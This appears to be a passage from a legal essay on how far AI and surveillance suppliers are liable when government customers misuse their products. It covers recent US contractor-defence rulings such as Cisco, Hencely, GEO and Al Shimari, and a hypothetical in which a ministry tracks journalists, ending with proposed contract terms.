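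Suppose an engineer repairs a search tool after learning that the police use it to find people they will torture. The engineer hates the torture but wants to keep the customer. Under the knowledge standard, the engineer is probably an accomplice if the repair made a substantial difference. Under the purpose standard, a defence lawyer would argue that the engineer's purpose was to earn a fee.

That defence may be weaker than it looks, because a court can infer purpose when someone helps repeatedly and the result is certain. Rethinking SLIC's *An arms trade case at the International Criminal Court* also points to Article 25(3)(d) of the Rome Statute, which has its own knowledge standard. It covers people who contribute to a crime by a group with a common purpose, and a police unit running a torture programme could be such a group. But the International Criminal Court tries only individuals,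 and only for the gravest crimes. Spying on journalists would seldom qualify unless it was part of a wider attack on civilians.

National courts can go further. In 2021 France's highest court ruled in a case about the cement company Lafarge's payments to armed groups in Syria. It held that a company can be complicit in crimes against humanity if it knows about them, even if it only wants to stay in business. The same year, French judges placed the surveillance company Amesys under formal investigation for complicity in torture over a system sold to Muammar Gaddafi's Libya.

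American civil law has moved the other way. Practitioners of the Falun Gong spiritual movement sued Cisco, alleging that it developed surveillance technology that let China identify and arrest them. They relied on the Alien Tort Statute of 1789, which lets foreigners sue in federal court over certain breaches of international law. In June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* that courts can't create new claims under that statute. It may now cover only three wrongs recognized in the eighteenth century, including piracy. The court also held that the Torture Victim Protection Act covers people who subject someone to torture but not those who help them do it.

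An American court hearing a claim like the one against Cisco will therefore never reach the dispute about knowledge and purpose. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group that filed a brief in the case, welcomed the end of "massive liability" for other parties' abuses overseas. According to the Harvard Undergraduate Law Review's *Cisco Systems v. Doe* (2026), Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the majority had severely curbed claims over American complicity in crimes such as torture, forced labour and genocide. The plaintiffs now argue that the trial court can still hear their claims under state law.

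### The defences of American contractors

A victim who finds a valid claim against a US government contractor may still face one of three defences.

The oldest of the government contractor defences comes from *Yearsley* (1940). A contractor building dikes on the Missouri River for the government washed away part of a neighbour's land. The Supreme Court held that the contractor wasn't liable for carrying out work that the government had validly authorised.

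*Boyle* (1988) concerned a Marine pilot who drowned because his helicopter's escape hatch opened outward, a design the military had specified. A manufacturer can defeat a claim over such a design if the government approved precise specifications, the product met them, and the manufacturer warned the government of the design's dangers.

The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the US government for many wrongs by its employees, but its combatant-activities exception keeps the government immune from claims arising out of wartime combat. Although the exception doesn't mention contractors, several appeal courts had extended the idea to firms working under military command. Three cases tested these defences in 2026.

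*GEO Group v. Menocal* concerns an immigration detention centre that GEO runs in Colorado for the federal government. According to the Federalist Society, GEO made detainees clean common areas under threat of up to 72 hours in solitary confinement, and paid them $1 a day for other work. Alejandro Menocal and other detainees sued in 2014. A judge rejected GEO's *Yearsley* defence in 2022 because the government had not directed or required GEO to force detainees to work or to limit their pay to $1 a day.

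On 25 February 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *The GEO Group, Inc. v. Menocal* (2026) that GEO could not appeal before trial. *Yearsley* is a defence, not an immunity from being sued, so a contractor that loses on it must normally wait until the case ends to appeal. Law Dork's *SCOTUS rejects GEO Group immunity argument* reports that even the Trump administration had called derived immunity "something of an oxymoron". GEO faces claims on behalf of about 60,000 detainees, according to Atkinson's *Justices Nix Fast Appeal in GEO $1-Per-Day Forced Labor Case* (2026). It sought another early appeal in the spring. Dupont's *Colo. Judge Says GEO Appeal Can't Oust Court's Jurisdiction* (2026) reports that a Colorado federal judge kept jurisdiction over a detainees' case against GEO on 27 August. This appears to be the same case. GEO's liability was still undecided.

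**Hencely v. Fluor.** In 2016 an Afghan employee of a Fluor subcontractor blew himself up at Bagram Airfield, killing five people and wounding 17. The military had vetted him and knew of his past links to the Taliban. But the Army mainly blamed Fluor, because Fluor's supervisors had let him take tools he didn't need and walk around unescorted for nearly an hour. Winston Hencely, a soldier whose skull was fractured in the blast, sued Fluor for negligence.

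On 22 April 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026) that the suit could continue. The majority held that federal law doesn't block a claim over conduct the military neither ordered nor authorised, even in a war zone. The case returned to the lower courts, so Fluor hasn't yet lost on the facts. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor Operating in a Combat* notes that the ruling also displaced the tests other appeal courts had used.

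**Al Shimari v. CACI.** CACI supplied interrogators at Abu Ghraib. Three Iraqis sued the company in 2008 over abuse there. In 2024 a jury found CACI liable for conspiracy to commit torture and cruel treatment, and awarded each man $3 million in compensation and $11 million in punitive damages. An appeals court upheld the $42 million verdict in March 2026. Then the Supreme Court decided *Cisco*, and on 28 August the Fourth Circuit reversed the judgment in *Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology* (2026) and ordered the trial court to dismiss the case. The dismissal is "without prejudice", so the men could sue again on other grounds, but time limits would probably bar a suit over events in 2003.

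According to Chambers' *Enemy of All Mankind* (2026), the March opinion also required contractors to prove that the government had specifically authorised their conduct. The court has since vacated that opinion, so drafters shouldn't cite it as settled law.

*Cisco* removed the type of claim the Iraqis had won on. But *Hencely* rejected the reasoning that a different appeal court used in 2009 to dismiss ordinary injury claims by other Abu Ghraib detainees. A foreigner harmed by a contractor in a future war may therefore do better with an ordinary negligence or assault claim than with a claim of torture under international law.

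### Whether following specifications protects an AI supplier

The government contractor defence usually won't protect an AI supplier, because agencies seldom specify models in the detail that *Boyle* requires. The Supreme Court repeated in *Hencely* that the defence generally doesn't cover a stock product, and most governments buy much the same model as banks and schools. The Court also recalled an example from *Boyle*, in which a manufacturer must still build an air conditioner safely if the government specifies only its cooling capacity. An order for a service that "identifies faces with 95 percent accuracy" similarly sets a result and leaves the supplier to decide how to train and test the model.

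The supplier's position is much stronger if the agency itself orders the dangerous feature. Suppose an agency tells the developer in writing to remove a safeguard against identifying people from their movements, and insists after the developer explains the danger. If the developer then does exactly what the agency asked, all three conditions of *Boyle* might be met.

Courts disagree about whether *Boyle* covers services, according to *How Justices' GEO Ruling Resets Gov't Contractor Litigation*, and the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, has generally limited it to military equipment. An AI model that an agency uses through the cloud looks more like a service than equipment. *Yearsley* applies to services, but only to work that the government lawfully authorised, so it wouldn't protect a supplier that followed an illegal order. Neither defence was designed for suppliers to foreign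 ministries.

Congress could protect AI suppliers from liability by statute, as it has done for contractors that test atomic weapons. It would do better to protect only suppliers that disclosed the danger in writing, since protecting all of them would remove the incentive to disclose.

### How much foreseeable misuse a supplier should answer for

One argument for holding suppliers responsible is that victims may be unable to get compensation from the government, which may be immune from suit or control the courts that would hear the case. The supplier profited from the sale, understands the product and can often afford to pay. If it had to pay damages for misuse it could have foreseen, it would investigate customers more carefully and charge more for dangerous work.

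The argument against making suppliers liable for foreseeable misuse is that elected governments should answer for their own decisions. A supplier that had to pay for every such misuse would need to watch its customer constantly and refuse anything doubtful, which would give it the veto that the Pentagon objected to in the Anthropic dispute. Small firms might leave the market. Limiting liability to foreseeable misuse would also exclude very little, because anyone can foresee that some police officer will misuse a general model.

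A supplier's responsibility for misuse should depend on what it knew, what it could control and what it could stop. Microsoft knew little about the Israeli military's phone recordings until a newspaper published its report, so it would be harsh to hold the company liable for everything before then. After the report, Microsoft had a specific allegation and could disable accounts, so a claim for later harm would have been much stronger if it had done nothing.

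A supplier shouldn't escape responsibility for misuse by arranging not to know about it or by signing away its power to stop it. What a customer tells the sales team should count as the company's knowledge. If a host agrees never to suspend an account, as the leaked Nimbus papers suggest Google and Amazon did, a court should ask what the host could have stopped under a reasonable contract. Under version B, a prompt referral to the judge should be enough to protect the host.

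### Evidence when the contract is secret

These questions don't help a victim who can't find out the answers. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and campaigners challenged an American surveillance law. The Supreme Court dismissed their case because they couldn't show that the government had intercepted their communications or certainly would. Only the government had that information, and it was secret.

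A lawsuit against a contractor can be dismissed to protect state secrets. Five men who said the CIA had flown them abroad for torture sued Jeppesen, a Boeing subsidiary that allegedly planned the flights. The government intervened, and in 2010 a federal appeals court dismissed the case by six votes to five because litigating it risked exposing state secrets. The ruling in *GEO* makes it harder for a contractor to delay a trial with an early appeal, but it doesn't limit the state secrets privilege. The dissenters in *Hencely* similarly worried that Fluor, the contractor, would demand sensitive documents and question commanders in order to blame the military.

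Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal offers a better model. A person who suspects unlawful surveillance can complain without first proving it, and the judges can examine secret files. In December 2024 the tribunal found that police in Northern Ireland had unlawfully spied on two investigative journalists, and awarded each £4,000. Complainants often can't see the evidence and have to trust judges who have heard much of the case without them. But a closed hearing is better than none, and it answers the dissenters' concern in *Hencely*.

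A tribunal for AI misuse should have power over suppliers as well as agencies. If a supplier or ministry has destroyed logs that it had a duty to keep, the tribunal should presume that the logs supported the victim's account. Otherwise a supplier or ministry would benefit from destroying evidence against it.

### The journalist case

Suppose the ministry in the example order is an interior ministry in a European country. Its contract contains version B, with an added term that forbids tracking any journalist without a court order. In January, one of the ministry's units starts looking for the sources of 12 reporters who have written about corruption. For 20 weeks, it matches phone location records with their articles without seeking a court order. In week 15, the police arrest one reporter.

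The host runs a copy of the model, so the developer doesn't see the prompts. The unit told the host that its account was for "media monitoring". In week 8 the service develops a fault, and the integrator's engineer recognises the reporters' names while repairing it. A manager tells the engineer to finish the job and keep quiet.

| Party | What it knew | Its main duty | Claim that could succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
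| Ministry | Everything | Get a court order and respect press freedom | Compensation for all 20 weeks |
| Integrator | The purpose, from week 8 | Not to assist a known abuse | Compensation for harm after week 8, if national law allows it |
| Developer | Nothing until the newspapers reported it | Disclose known flaws in the model | None |
| Host | The unit's name and "media monitoring" | Keep records and report any known misuse | None, if it kept the records |
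| Evaluator | That the model could match locations | Test competently and report honestly | None |

The claim against the ministry is the strongest. Article 4 attributes its officials' acts to the state, and those officials ignored a limit the ministry had accepted in writing. The reporters would normally start in the national courts and could then go to the European Court of Human Rights. In 2021 that court found that Britain's bulk interception of communications had violated press freedom because it lacked adequate protection for journalists' confidential material.

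The **integrator** faces real legal risk because it not only stayed silent after learning what the tool was for but also repaired it. Suppose a court values the reporters' harm at $600,000, of which $400,000, including the arrest, came after week 8. The integrator should share liability for the $400,000 but not for the earlier $200,000. If the tracking was a crime, the manager could also be prosecuted as an accomplice. The manager's knowledge would probably be enough to convict if the law requires only that an accomplice know about the crime, but it might not be if the law requires that an accomplice intend to help it succeed.

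The **developer** couldn't see the misuse or stop it. It would have had both knowledge and control if the integrator had reported the fault as "model refuses to name a reporter's source" and the developer had sent a version that complied. Its position would then be close to the integrator's. If the developer is American and the reporters sued it in the United States, *Cisco* would rule out a claim for aiding a breach of international law, so the reporters would have to rely on state law.

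The **host** had a vague label, and a competent employee could have taken the account for a press office's. The host would have had to refer the matter to the judge only if its staff had learned the real purpose. The **evaluator** tested whether the service leaked personal records, as the integrator had asked. It would be liable only if it had claimed, without checking, that the model refused to track people.

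The result would differ if the ministry were a US federal agency. American courts rarely award damages against federal officials for breaches of constitutional rights, so the reporters would have more reason to sue the integrator. The integrator would plead *Yearsley*, saying that the agency had ordered the repair. The reporters would answer that the contract forbade the tracking, so the unit had no authority to order help with it. If the judge agreed with the reporters, the integrator could not appeal until after a trial.

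### Terms that would change the result

Several of these outcomes depend on gaps in the contract that a drafter can close.

- **Referral.** Version B says that a supplier "may" refer a suspected breach to the judge. It should say "shall, within two working days of learning of it". The integrator would then have been in breach by week 9, even if it had never touched the tool.
- **Logs.** The judge will need the prompts as well as the usage records, because only the prompts show whom the unit searched for. The integrator should store both where the ministry can't delete them.
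- **Notice to victims.** The ministry should tell people whom it has tracked unlawfully within 30 days of discovering it, unless the judge allows a delay. Otherwise only the arrested reporter may ever sue.
- **Indemnities.** An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's liability. The ministry should indemnify suppliers that it misled, including their legal costs, and suppliers should indemnify the ministry for defects. Neither promise should cover a party that knowingly took part in the abuse.
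- **Insurance.** Each supplier should insure against defects and break-ins. Insurers usually exclude deliberate wrongdoing, so a policy would probably not pay the integrator's $400,000. The ministry should therefore hold back part of the integrator's fee until any claims are settled.

Suppliers to the US government should get an indemnity before they sign, if the agency has the legal power to give one. CACI sought reimbursement from the United States, but the March opinion in *Al Shimari* held that sovereign immunity barred the claim, according to Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *Government contractor liable for abuses at Abu Ghraib* (2026). The August ruling made the claim moot, so the court did not have to revisit it. Suppliers will pass some of the cost of this risk on to the buyer anyway. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) reported that defence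 contractors were poised to reconsider their pricing after *Hencely*.

The most important addition is a right for the victim, who otherwise depends on the ministry or a supplier to enforce the contract:

> *A person whom the Ministry tracks in breach of this contract may claim compensation from the Ministry. That person may also claim from any Supplier that knew of the breach and either assisted it or failed to refer it to the judge. A Supplier is liable only for harm that occurs after it knew.*

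English law lets a contract give outsiders enforceable rights, and American law often does too, but US agencies can't waive the government's immunity by contract alone. The ministry and the integrator could also agree to delete the clause before anyone learned of the tracking. The legislature should therefore put the right in a statute and require agencies to publish the clause even when the rest of the contract is secret.
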